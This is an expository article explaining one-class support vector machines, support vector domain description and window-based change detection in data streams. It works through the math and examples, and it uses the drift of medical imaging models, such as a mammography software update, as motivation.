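# Novelty detection with one-class support vector machines and change detection in data streams

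## What it means for a deployed model to meet unfamiliar data

A machine learning model learns a rule from training data and then applies it to new inputs. Whoever deploys the model assumes that these inputs will resemble the training data. Often they stop doing so, for example when a hospital replaces a scanner, a laboratory switches to another test kit, or the group of people being tested changes. A classifier still returns a score for any input in the right format, and the score usually doesn't show whether the training data contained anything similar.

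Novelty detection is the task of recognising a single data point unlike the data the detector was trained on. Change detection is the task of determining whether the distribution of a stream of data points, meaning how likely each possible input is, has changed as new points arrive. *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) introduced the one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around normal data. *Detecting Change in Data Streams* (Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke, 2004) presented a method that compares an older window of a stream with a recent one.

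### A mammography machine gets new software

A study of breast screening in Scotland shows why anyone would want novelty detection or change detection. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2023), de Vries and colleagues ran a commercial model on the mammograms from 55,916 past screening visits. The model gives each woman's images a score between 0 and 1, and a score at or above a threshold means that she should be recalled for more tests. The study was retrospective, so the scores did not affect anyone's care.

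The model's monthly recall rate jumped at different dates on different X-ray units, although the units were all of one make and model. Using the image headers, the team traced the jumps to a software update on the units, from version 1.7 to version 1.8. The model itself had not changed, but it would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women in a month under the old version and between 23.8% and 38.6% under the new one. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the update and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

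A model can go wrong in this way and still tell sick from healthy. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) explain in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* that new image characteristics may shift all the scores up or down together. Cancers then still score higher than healthy tissue, but a threshold chosen on the old images is no longer suitable. The Scottish remedy was to use a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 and 0.4319.

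An ordinary procedure might have dealt with the update if everyone had known about it. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology tools* (2026) classes a new scanner model as a "major change" that calls for full re-validation. For an upgrade within the same scanner model, it allows a lighter check, which includes testing whether the deployed model's outputs stay stable. That check would probably have exposed the Scottish jump, but it depends on someone knowing about the upgrade, and the researchers began their study with no known differences between the machines.

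### One odd input, or a different stream

Suppose that the average brightness of a mammogram ranges from 40 to 60, and that a unit images 1,000 women a month. One day an image of a technician's test object, with an average brightness of 95, reaches the model by mistake. That image is a novelty, and the model's score for it is meaningless, but the stream has not changed. If such mistakes happen at a steady rate of about once a month, they are part of the stable distribution, and a change detector should not raise an alarm.

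Now suppose that half the women have dense breast tissue and images with a brightness near 55, while the other half have images near 45. The screening van moves to a district with younger women, and the split becomes 80 to 20. The average brightness rises from 50 to 53. The training data contain hundreds of images like each new one, so a novelty detector has no reason to flag any of them. Detecting the change requires looking at the images as a group.

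Researchers create this second kind of shift by sampling real images in new proportions. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis of AI performance drift*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) cut the share of women in a set of chest X-rays from 44% to 25%. Each X-ray was no more unusual than before, and several of the change detectors they tried missed the shift.

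Real data often differ from training data in several ways at once. *The silent trial*, a study of a model that reads kidney images, reports a steep fall in performance when the model was applied to new patients. These patients were younger (35 weeks old on average, against 61), more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side (42% against 36%), and their images looked different even after identical processing. Any of these differences might have caused the fall.

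### Input change and label-rule change

An input change alters P(X), the distribution of the inputs, but not P(Y | X), the probability of each answer, or label, Y given the input X. The right answer for each input therefore stays the same. In a label-rule change, P(Y | X) alters, and so does the right answer for a given input. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) call these virtual drift and real drift, respectively, in *One or two things we know about concept drift*.

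The Scottish update looks like an input change. The images came out differently, but a radiologist could still read them. The first reader found 85.4% of the screen-detected cancers before the update and 87.9% after. A label-rule change would occur if the screening programme decided to recall women for a small calcification that it used to ignore. The images would stay the same, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal that some of the model's answers were now wrong.

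A change in a measuring instrument can alter both the inputs a model receives and the correct prediction for a given input. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at Clalit Health Services that predicts hospital admissions from 48 features, including the level of a blood enzyme, LDH. In March 2023 Clalit began using a new LDH kit. The recorded values drifted over the following 18 months, and Clalit's input monitoring detected the drift. If, for example, the new kit reads a tenth higher on the same blood, a patient recorded at 220 would have been recorded at 200 with the old kit, so the correct risk for a reading of 220 also changes.

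Changes in disease frequency have a similar effect. Suppose a shadow appears in half of all cancers and in 1% of healthy breasts. If 1% of the women have cancer, a woman with the shadow has a 34% chance of having it. If 2% do, her chance is 51%, and the shadow also appears more often.

### What the operator has to work with

The obvious way to check whether a model still works is to compare its answers with the correct ones, but in screening those take years to establish. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) needed up to 39 months of follow-up to determine who had cancer. When they ran the same model on live cases, they could not wait that long, so after two weeks they used the recall rate as a stand-in. Labels also cost money because experts have to produce them, and Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues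 (2024) point out in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that automatic labelling can itself go wrong when the data drift. Even prompt labels would include few positive cases, since the Scottish visits yielded 450 screen-detected cancers, about eight per thousand women.

That leaves the inputs and the model's outputs. The outputs did reveal the Scottish update, but they are not a reliable way to detect shifts. In one test by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, on 250 mammography exams at a time, comparing outputs detected only 25% of the scanner shifts, while comparing image features detected at least 80% with every feature extractor except one with random weights. Detecting a shift does not show whether the model is making more mistakes.

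Any such comparison can raise a false alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change. Suppose that an operator compares the recall rate among 1,000 women with the rate among the next 1,000, and that the true rate is 10% throughout. The difference between the two windows' rates will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If the operator raises an alarm whenever the two windows' rates differ by more than 1.96 standard deviations, or 2.6 points, 5% of comparisons will produce a false alarm. This probability of a false alarm, which the operator accepts in advance, is called the significance level.

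The drawback is that the alarm misses many real changes. With those windows, a true rise from 10% to 11% sets it off only about one time in eight. With windows of 10,000 women, the same rise sets it off about two times in three, but the operator has to wait ten times as long to fill them. Kore and colleagues found the same trade-off when they raised the proportion of men in a set of chest X-rays. With 500 images, their test never reached the 5% significance level, and with 4,000 it did so only after a 40% increase.

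These calculations, like those of Kifer and colleagues, assume that inputs are sampled independently, so that each is drawn from the distribution without regard to the others. The textbook chapter *Dealing with Change* calls this assumption "admittedly dubious, or patently false", because faults and events come in bursts. Dependence between inputs can greatly raise the false alarm rate. Suppose that the operator counts 1,000 images from 250 women, four from each, and the model flags either all four of a woman's images or none. The flagged share then has twice the standard deviation that the formula gives, and a test of that share against a known rate of 10%, set to give false alarms 5% of the time, gives them about a third of the time.

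Setting a threshold also requires held-out data, meaning examples not used in fitting. A boundary fitted to 1,000 images reflects the quirks of those images as well as their general pattern, so the fraction of them that falls outside it is a poor estimate of the fraction of new images that will. In the Scottish study, the vendor reset the threshold using one set of screens, and de Vries and colleagues then measured the recall rate on 45,444 others.

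### Similarity as a number

"Unlike the training data" needs a measure of likeness. A kernel is a function that takes two points and returns a score for their similarity. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / c),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the points and c is a positive number that the user picks. Describe each image by two numbers, brightness and contrast, and set c = 2. An image at (1, 1) has similarity 1 with itself. With an image at (1, 2), a distance of 1 away, the similarity is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. With one at (3, 1) it is 0.14, and with one at (5, 1) it is 0.0003, practically nothing. The choice of c decides what counts as near: at c = 32, that last pair scores 0.61.

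A kernel also equals the dot product (found by multiplying matching coordinates, then adding) of two points after they are transformed into another space, called the feature space. For example, the kernel k(x, y) = xy + x²y² takes two single numbers, and for 2 and 3 it gives 6 + 36 = 42. Transforming each number x into the pair (x, x²) gives (2, 4) and (3, 9), whose dot product is also 6 + 36 = 42. The feature space of the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so the coordinates can't be written out, but the kernel formula gives the dot product without them. An algorithm that needs only dot products can therefore draw a flat boundary in the feature space, and in the original space that boundary can curve around the data.

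### Density thresholds and control charts

Neither task was new in 1999. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, identified novel inputs as a possible source of error in neural networks in routine use, and tested a measure of novelty on the problem of monitoring oil flow in pipelines. The standard method was to estimate the probability density f(x) of normal data, which is high where such data are common, and to call a point abnormal when f(x) falls below a threshold κ. Roberts and Tarassenko (1994), in *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*, built the density from a sum of Gaussians and used it to find epileptic seizures in a medical recording. They wanted fewer thresholds to be set by rule of thumb.

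The threshold κ is hard to set because a density value means little by itself. *Extending the Generalised Pareto Distribution for Novelty Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2013) gives the peak of a standard Gaussian density as 0.0635 in three dimensions and 0.0016 in seven, so a κ of 0.01 that rejects only the edges of the distribution in three dimensions rejects everything in seven. The paper also reports the usual argument against density estimation, which is that the user wants a boundary, and estimating the density everywhere is harder than finding one. Density estimation is much harder for images with thousands of pixels. The one-class support vector machine finds the boundary directly.

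Engineers monitored streams with control charts, which track a chosen statistic and signal when it moves outside its normal range. *Dealing with Change* describes the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which starts from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a reading under normal conditions. The chart converts each new reading x to z = (x − μ)/σ, adds z − k to a running total, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and gives an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. A common choice for k is half the shift the user wants to detect, and h is typically between 3 and 5.

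Suppose mammogram brightness has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. If an update raises the mean to 55, each image adds 0.5 on average to the CUSUM total, and the alarm comes after about nine images. The method is quick and takes little computation, and researchers still use it in medical AI. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites work that ran CUSUM charts on model inputs.

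But suppose the update makes the images alternate between 40 and 60. The mean is still 50, so the total alternates between 1.5 and 0 and never gets near 4, even though no image now looks like the typical image of a month ago. A second chart that tracks the spread of the readings would catch this, but the user of a control chart has to guess beforehand which statistic will change. Kifer and colleagues wanted a test that would work without that guess, for data from any distribution, and with a guarantee on its false alarms.

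## 1999 to 2001: the one-class support vector machine

Schölkopf and colleagues defined novelty detection in terms of probability. The normal data come from an unknown distribution P. The user picks a number ν (the Greek letter nu) between 0 and 1, and the method looks for a "simple" region of the input space that a new point from P has probability ν of falling outside. With ν = 0.05, about one normal mammogram in twenty would cause a false alarm.

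Many different regions can hold 95% of the data. If brightness readings are spread evenly between 40 and 60, the range from 40 to 59 holds 95% of them, and so does the range from 41 to 60. The region above 41 also holds 95%, but it includes the technician's test object, which has a brightness of 95. A method therefore needs a criterion that favors small regions. The one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) finds a region that is small in the kernel's feature space, so the result depends on the user's choice of kernel.

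Thresholding a density has a similar weakness. An operator who records the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness gets different density values for the same images, and may reject different ones. Some data have no density, for example if contrast is an exact function of brightness, so that all the images lie on a curve. The one-class SVM still works on such data.

### Earlier attempts

Vladimir Vapnik and Aleksandr Lerner published a linear version of the idea, which they called generalised portraits, in Moscow in 1963. Lerner ran a laboratory at the Institute of Automation and Remote Control, where Vapnik was a new doctoral student working with an engineer, Alexey Chervonenkis. According to *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015), the institute let Lerner's group work on pattern recognition so that the group would compete with another laboratory.

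In *On a Class of Perceptrons*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1964) represent each object as a vector of length 1. A single vector, the portrait, represents a class of objects, and each portrait has a threshold. A new object belongs to the class if its dot product with the portrait exceeds the threshold. An object that exceeds none of the thresholds belongs to no known class, so the method could already detect novelties. The best portrait maximizes the smallest dot product with the training examples of its class. It is a weighted sum of a few extreme examples, so the machine needs to store only those.

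Schölkopf and colleagues suggest two reasons why this line of research then stopped for more than three decades. First, the boundary had to be flat in the original space, so it could not separate training points at −1 and 1 on a line, for example, from the origin between them. Second, the method could not handle outliers, so a single faulty image in the training set could ruin the boundary or make separation impossible. There was also a cultural reason, according to the pattern recognition blog 37steps. Western researchers thought in terms of overlapping probability densities, and a rule that depended on distances to the nearest few objects looked far too sensitive to noise. Interest grew only after the two-class support vector machine appeared in 1995.

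Part of the motivation in 1999 came from learning theory. In *Learning Distributions by Their Density Levels*, Lindenbaum and Ben-David (1997) set up a mathematical model of learning the high-density areas of an unknown distribution from unlabelled random points, a task they noted that research on computational learnability had not addressed before. There was still no practical algorithm for data with many dimensions. Ben-David later co-wrote the 2004 paper on change detection.

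### Separating the data from the origin

The one-class SVM maps every point x to a vector Φ(x) in the feature space of the kernel, so that Φ(x)·Φ(y) = k(x, y). It then fits a hyperplane, the many-dimensional counterpart of a flat plane, to separate the training points from the origin. A vector w gives the direction the hyperplane faces, and a number ρ (rho) is the threshold. The method accepts x if w·Φ(x) ≥ ρ and rejects it otherwise. The margin is the distance from the origin to the hyperplane, ρ/‖w‖. A larger margin is better because it leaves less room beyond the hyperplane for anything other than the data.

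Separating the data from the origin makes sense with a Gaussian kernel. The vector w is a weighted sum of mapped training points, so w·Φ(x) is a weighted sum of the similarities between x and those points. A point unlike all of them therefore scores almost zero, close to the origin's score of exactly zero. Schölkopf, Platt and Smola (2000), in *Kernel Method for Percentile Feature Extraction*, instead separate a chosen fraction of a class from the overall mean of the data.

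With a Gaussian kernel, a separating hyperplane always exists. Every point has similarity 1 with itself, so all the mapped points have length 1. Every similarity is positive, so the angle between any two mapped points is less than 90 degrees. Let w be the sum of the mapped training points. The dot product of w with any one of them is 1, from that point's similarity with itself, plus a positive number for each of the others. Every training point therefore scores at least 1 while the origin scores 0, and the hyperplane with ρ = 1 separates them. This holds even for the points −1 and 1, which no flat boundary could separate from the origin on the original line.

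That hyperplane is usually not the best one. To find the best, and to allow for outliers, the method solves an optimisation problem, known as the primal problem. For l training points x₁ to xₗ, it is:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νl)) Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·Φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The first two terms produce the large margin. Ignoring the ξᵢ, let m be the greatest distance from the origin that a hyperplane with a given direction can reach before it passes a training point. If w has length s, then ρ = sm, and the first two terms equal ½s² − sm. This is smallest when s = m, where it equals −½m², so the direction with the largest m has the lowest minimum.

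The slack variables ξᵢ (xi) allow for outliers. Each ξᵢ is the amount by which a training point falls short of the threshold, and it is zero for a point that reaches it. Each unit of slack adds 1/(νl) to the objective, so ν controls roughly how many training points fall below the threshold. Raising ρ by a small amount δ subtracts δ from the objective but adds δ/(νl) for each training point already below the threshold. With w held fixed, raising ρ therefore lowers the objective as long as fewer than νl points are below. With 1,000 images and ν = 0.05, that limit is about 50 points.

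### From the primal problem to a usable rule

The feature space of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so a computer can't search over w directly. The standard way round this is to give each constraint a multiplier, a non-negative number that acts as a price for breaking it. With αᵢ for the first set of constraints and βᵢ for the second, the combined expression, called the Lagrangian, is

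L = ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νl)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − Σᵢ αᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) − ρ + ξᵢ) − Σᵢ βᵢξᵢ.

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to w, ρ and each ξᵢ are zero. This gives three conditions:

w = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ),

Σᵢ αᵢ = 1,

αᵢ = 1/(νl) − βᵢ.

Because βᵢ can't be negative, αᵢ can't exceed 1/(νl). Substituting the conditions back into L removes w, ρ and the slack, and leaves the dual problem:

minimise ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

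subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(νl) and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

Only kernel values remain, and there is one unknown for each training point however many dimensions the feature space has. The method distributes a total weight of 1 over the training points, and no point may receive more than the cap of 1/(νl). The sum is large when similar points both have large weights, so the solution favours points with few close neighbours. Points deep inside a crowd usually get no weight. The points with non-zero weight are the support vectors, and the decision rule needs only them:

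f(x) = sgn(Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) − ρ),

where sgn gives +1, for acceptance, if the bracket is zero or more, and −1 otherwise.

The threshold ρ comes from the same solution. At the optimum, a multiplier can be positive only if its constraint holds with equality. If a training point's weight αᵢ lies strictly between zero and the cap, both αᵢ and βᵢ are positive. The first gives w·Φ(xᵢ) = ρ − ξᵢ, and the second gives ξᵢ = 0. The point therefore lies exactly on the boundary and its score equals the threshold, so ρ = Σⱼ αⱼk(xⱼ, xᵢ). Weinstein (2009) notes in the seminar slides *Support Vector Novelty Detection* that the threshold doesn't have to be guessed or tuned, which is an advantage over picking a density level κ by hand.

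### Three points on a line

In this example, the training points are 0, 1 and 4, and the kernel is k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²). The similarity between 0 and 1 is 0.368. The similarity between 1 and 4 is 0.0001, and between 0 and 4 it is smaller, so both count as zero in the arithmetic below.

With ν = 2/3 and l = 3, the cap on each weight is 1/2. Suppose that all three points lie on the boundary, so that each scores ρ. The points 0 and 1 then have equal weights, a, and 4 has weight b. The score of 0 is a + 0.368a, and the score of 4 is b. Setting both equal to ρ, with 2a + b = 1, gives a = 0.297, b = 0.406 and ρ = 0.406. No weight reaches the cap, so this is the solution, and the rule accepts all three training points. The isolated point has the largest weight because it has no neighbour to add to its score.

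With ν = 0.9 the cap falls to 0.370. This is less than the 0.406 required for the point 4 to reach the boundary, so its weight stops at 0.370 and the other two points get 0.315 each. The points 0 and 1 both score 1.368 × 0.315 = 0.431, which is now the threshold. The point 4 scores only 0.370, so the rule rejects it.

The same sum scores new points. A point at 0.5 has similarity 0.779 with both 0 and 1, so it scores 0.490 and passes. A point at 2 scores 0.128 and fails, with most of its score coming from its similarity of 0.368 with the point at 1.

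Training a one-class support vector machine with a general-purpose solver takes time that grows with the cube of the number of training points, which soon becomes too slow. *Estimating the support of a high-dimensional distribution*, published by Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues in *Neural Computation* in 2001, gives a full account of the method and includes a faster algorithm. The algorithm adapts sequential minimal optimisation, a way of training ordinary support vector machines. It changes two weights at a time, because changing only one would break the rule that the weights add up to 1.

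In the example, suppose the algorithm starts from equal weights of 1/3. The point 0 then scores 0.456 and the point 4 scores 0.333, so the algorithm moves some weight from 0 to 4. The best amount to move is the difference between the scores divided by k(0, 0) + k(4, 4) − 2k(0, 4), which is 0.123/2, or 0.061. If this would take a weight past its cap, the algorithm moves only enough to reach the cap. It then picks another pair and continues until no move lowers the objective.

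### What ν guarantees

The example illustrates a general result called the ν-property. The parameter ν is an upper bound on the fraction of training points that lie strictly outside the boundary (the outliers) and a lower bound on the fraction that are support vectors.

The proof uses the constraints that the weights add up to 1 and that each is at most 1/(νl). An outlier has ξᵢ > 0, so βᵢ must be zero, and the third condition above then gives αᵢ = 1/(νl). At most νl points can have this weight without the total exceeding 1, so there are at most νl outliers. There are also at least νl support vectors, because fewer could not bring the total to 1.

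With 1,000 images and ν = 0.05, at most 50 images lie outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors. In the three-point example with ν = 0.9, νl is 2.7, so at most two points can be outliers and all three must be support vectors. The solution has only one outlier, because the bounds can be loose when data are few. The point 4 stays inside the boundary for every ν up to about 0.82.

The two fractions differ by the support vectors that lie exactly on the boundary. Schölkopf and colleagues prove that, as the training set grows, both fractions approach ν with probability 1. Their proof assumes that the points are drawn independently from P, that P has no discrete components (no single value has a positive probability), and that the kernel is analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and not constant. The Gaussian kernel meets both kernel conditions.

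The condition on P matters because identical points always get the same score. If a measurement is 0 for 60% of patients and 5 for the other 40%, the fraction of outliers can only be 0%, 40%, 60% or 100%, so it will not approach 10% even with more data. Repeated images from one woman break the independence condition.

The cap also limits how much an outlier can affect the boundary. In the example with ν = 0.9, moving the rejected point from 4 to 400 leaves the weights at 0.315, 0.315 and 0.370 and the threshold at 0.431, although it would change the average of the points a lot. Schölkopf and colleagues prove a related result, that moving an outlier slightly in the direction of w in the feature space doesn't change the hyperplane.

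This protection works only if ν is high enough. With ν = 2/3, the point 4 counts as normal, and it would still count as normal if it were moved to 400. If 3% of an operator's training images are faulty and ν is 0.01, the boundary has to enclose at least two thirds of the faulty images.

At the other extreme, ν = 1, the cap is 1/l and every training point must have that weight. The score is then the average similarity of x to all the training points, which, after rescaling, is a standard density estimate called a Parzen windows estimate. The one-class SVM is therefore closely related to density estimation, although it is defined geometrically. For a smaller ν it also thresholds a density, but one that is built only from the support vectors and has to be accurate only near the boundary.

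### A ball instead of a hyperplane

At a conference in Bruges in April 1999, David Tax and Robert Duin of Delft University of Technology presented a method that needs no origin. Tax and Duin (1999), in *Data Domain Description using Support Vectors*, look for the smallest ball that contains most of the data. They called it the support vector domain description, and the usual abbreviation is SVDD. With centre a and radius R, the problem in the feature space is:

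minimise R² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to ‖Φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The constant C sets the price of leaving a training point outside. The same steps as before lead to a centre a = Σᵢ αᵢΦ(xᵢ) and to a dual problem:

maximise Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, xᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ)

subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σᵢ αᵢ = 1.

With a Gaussian kernel, k(xᵢ, xᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum equals the total weight, which is also 1. Because this sum is constant, maximising the objective means minimising Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). If C = 1/(νl), this is the dual problem of the one-class SVM, so the weights are the same and the centre of the ball is the vector w.

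The decisions are the same too. The squared distance from a new point to the centre is

1 − 2 Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) + Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ),

and only the middle term depends on x. A short distance to the centre therefore means a high one-class SVM score, and both methods place the cut-off at the training points on the boundary. In the three-point example with ν = 0.9, R² is 0.547. The squared distance is 0.428 for the new point at 0.5, 0.668 for the training point 4 and 1.152 for the new point at 2, so the ball also accepts the first and rejects the other two.

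All the mapped points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. A small ball that encloses them cuts a cap off that sphere, and a hyperplane can cut off the same cap. The hyperplane with the largest margin cuts off the smallest cap that contains all the points.

The two methods differ when k(x, x) varies from point to point. One example is the dot product on brightness, k(x, y) = xy, with training images between 40 and 60 and no outliers allowed. The hyperplane method accepts everything from 40 upwards, including the test object at 95. The ball has its centre at 50 and a radius of 10, so it rejects the test object. Tax and Duin found that the most remote training points determine the whole ball with a polynomial kernel, so they preferred the Gaussian kernel.

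### Searching a set of digits for mistakes

Schölkopf and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The collection has 9,298 images of 16 by 16 pixels, and by convention the last 2,007 form the test set. Researchers knew that some of the test digits were hard or impossible to classify because they were badly cut out or mislabeled. The team wanted to see whether a one-class SVM would find these digits.

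The team fitted the method directly to the 2,007 test images, using a Gaussian kernel of width c = 128 and ν = 5%. They added ten inputs to each image's 256 pixels to encode its label. Without these, the method could not have distinguished a well-written 7 labelled 1 from any other well-written 7. Fitting took 36 seconds on a 450 MHz Pentium II, a desktop processor of the time.

They then ranked the images by how far each fell below the threshold ρ and printed the worst 20. Most were strange shapes or had the wrong label. The worst, labelled 9, fell 0.00513 below the threshold, and the twentieth fell 0.00048 below. This is good evidence that the ranking puts odd images near the top. But the judgement was by eye, nobody counted the odd images that the method missed, and the method was tested on the same images it had been fitted to.

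In 2001 Schölkopf and colleagues published results on the same images for 18 values of ν. Weinstein reproduces them, and six of the rows are:

| ν | Outliers | Support vectors | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 36 |
| 5% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 36 |
| 10% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 65 |
| 20% | 16.9% | 22.6% | 193 |
| 50% | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1,284 |
| 90% | 89.4% | 90.1% | 2,349 |

The fraction of outliers stays below ν and the fraction of support vectors stays above it, as the proof requires. The bounds are close for large ν but loose for the small values that someone looking for rare faults would use. At ν = 5%, the boundary could have left out 100 images but left out only about 28. Someone who wants to inspect the strangest 5% of a data set would do better to rank the images by score and take the bottom 5%.

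### False alarms on new data

The ν-property concerns counts of training points, whereas the original aim concerned new points. The early papers state that aim differently. In the 1999 conference paper, the aim is to find a region that a new point falls outside with probability equal to ν. ν only has to bound this probability in the poster *Single-class Support Vector Machines* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 1999) and the Microsoft technical report *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution* (Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999).

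With a finite training set, the ν-property guarantees neither. In the three-point example with ν = 2/3, no training point falls outside the boundary, but the rule accepts only the interval from 0 to 1 and an interval less than 0.001 wide at 4. It rejects a new point at 4.1, which scores 0.402, just under the threshold of 0.406.

Schölkopf and colleagues therefore proved a separate bound for new points. The 2001 version says that, for a training set of l independent points, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any γ > 0. The chance that a new point from the same distribution scores below ρ − γ is at most

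(2/l)(k + log(l²/(2δ))),

where

k = c₁ log(c₂γ̂²l)/γ̂² + (2D/γ̂) log(e((2l − 1)γ̂/(2D) + 1)) + 2.

Here the logarithms are to base 2, γ̂ is γ/‖w‖, D is the total slack of the training points, and the constants c₁ and c₂ are about 170,000 and 0.000016.

The bound covers false alarms but not missed novelties. It applies to a region slightly larger than the fitted one, with a threshold of ρ − γ instead of ρ. It doesn't necessarily shrink to zero as data accumulate, because every training point outside the larger region adds at least γ to D.

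The 1999 bound improved in form on Lindenbaum and Ben-David's, which depends on the square root of the ratio of the complexity of the set of possible regions to the number of training points. The newer bound depends on a similar ratio without the square root. If the ratio is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which is ten times larger. In practice, the constants are far too large for the bound to be useful. With a million training points, no slack and γ̂ = 1, the 2001 formula bounds a probability by about 1.4, but probabilities never exceed 1. Weinstein also calls the bound too loose to apply directly.

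The theory did lead to one piece of practical advice. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend loosening the threshold from ρ to ηρ, where η (eta) is a number below 1, whenever the rule has to work on new data. In the three-point example, η = 0.9 widens the accepted region to roughly −0.2 to 1.2 and 3.7 to 4.3, so it now includes the point at 4.1. The theory doesn't give a value for η, but an operator can choose one by lowering the threshold until an acceptable share of held-out normal images falls outside the boundary.

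Tax and Duin had a simpler way to estimate the false alarm rate, based on leaving out one training point and fitting the ball to the rest. If the missing point was not a support vector, the ball doesn't change and still accepts it. If it was one, the ball can shrink, and they assume that it then rejects the point. The estimated false alarm rate is therefore the fraction of training points that are support vectors. For the postal digits at ν = 5%, this is 10.6%, compared with the 1.4% of training images that lay outside. In the three-point example, it is 100%, which is right because a rule fitted to any two of the points rejects the third.

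A second digit experiment in the 2001 article measured false alarms on new data. Schölkopf and colleagues fitted a one-class SVM to the zeros in the postal training set, then applied it to the test set. With ν = 5%, 4% of the training zeros lay outside the boundary and 6% were support vectors, but the rule rejected 9% of the new zeros, nearly twice ν. Some of those may have been badly cut or wrongly labelled, in which case rejecting them was correct. The rule also accepted 7% of the test digits from 1 to 9. With ν = 50%, it accepted none of these but rejected 56% of the new zeros.

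The experiment could measure missed novelties only because the other nine digits served as novelties. Tax and Duin point out that the rate of missed novelties can't be estimated from normal data alone, and that any estimate needs assumptions about what the novelties will look like. A hospital, for example, has plenty of normal mammograms but none that show how the next software update will change the images.

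The results also depend on the width of the Gaussian kernel. On artificial data, Schölkopf and colleagues kept ν at 0.5 and reduced the width c from 0.5 to 0.1. A few stray points that the boundary had ignored then became part of the normal region. They gave no rule for choosing the width. For the postal digits, they used a value common for two-class machines on the same data, and they called the general problem a "formidable task".

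## 2004: detecting change by comparing two windows of a stream

The one-class SVM tests each point separately, so it misses a change in the mix of points when every new point still looks ordinary. In 2004 Kifer and colleagues, then at Cornell University, published a method for detecting such changes. They noted that most programs for data streams adapted to change by discarding old data or giving it less weight, and that nobody had formally defined a change. They assumed that each point is drawn independently from some probability distribution, and said a change occurs when two successive points come from different distributions.

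Besides limiting false alarms for data from any distribution, their test had to limit missed changes and tell the user what had changed. The Wilcoxon test, a standard test that assumes nothing about the form of the distribution, can miss changes because it ranks the readings from two samples together and checks only whether one sample tends to rank higher. If a software update makes the brightness of mammograms alternate between 40 and 60, as in the control chart example, the low and high readings cancel out and the Wilcoxon test detects nothing.

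### A fixed window and a sliding one

The algorithm keeps a reference window, which holds the first m₁ points of the stream, and a current window, which holds the latest m₂. Each new point replaces the oldest point in the current window. The algorithm then computes a distance d between the two windows and raises an alarm if d exceeds a threshold α. After an alarm, it empties both windows and refills the reference window with the points that follow.

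The reference window has to stay fixed to detect gradual change. Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 5 and rises by 0.001 with each image, and each window holds 200 images. If the two windows were adjacent and moved forward together, their means would always differ by about 0.2, less than the chance variation of 0.5. With a fixed reference window, the means differ by about 5 after 5,000 images.

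No single window size suits every change, because large windows reveal smaller changes but take longer to fill with new data after a sudden change. The algorithm therefore runs several pairs of windows in parallel, each with its own sizes and threshold. When any pair detects a change, the algorithm resets all of them.

### Why total variation is too sensitive

That leaves the choice of the distance d. An obvious candidate is total variation, which takes the set of values whose probability differs most between the two distributions and doubles the difference. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common. (Kifer and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1, which doesn't fit the doubling in their own formula.)

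Total variation counts differences that don't matter in practice. For example, suppose numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the distribution then changes so that the ninth decimal digit is never 5. No practical use of the data would be affected, but the total variation distance is 0.2 because numbers with a 5 in that place used to have a probability of 0.1.

The other problem is that samples may not reveal even a large total variation distance. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Batu, Fortnow and colleagues, 2010) describes a pair of distributions that are very hard to tell apart. When there are a million possible values, both distributions give half their probability to the same 10,000 values, and each spreads the other half over 250,000 rare values that never occur under the other distribution. The total variation distance between them is 1, half the maximum.

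We then draw 1,000 points from each and count the matches, meaning pairs of equal points with one from each sample. The expected count is 26 if both samples come from the same distribution (25 on the common values and one on a rare value) and 25 if they come from different distributions. The count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5, so a difference of one match can't reliably distinguish the two cases.

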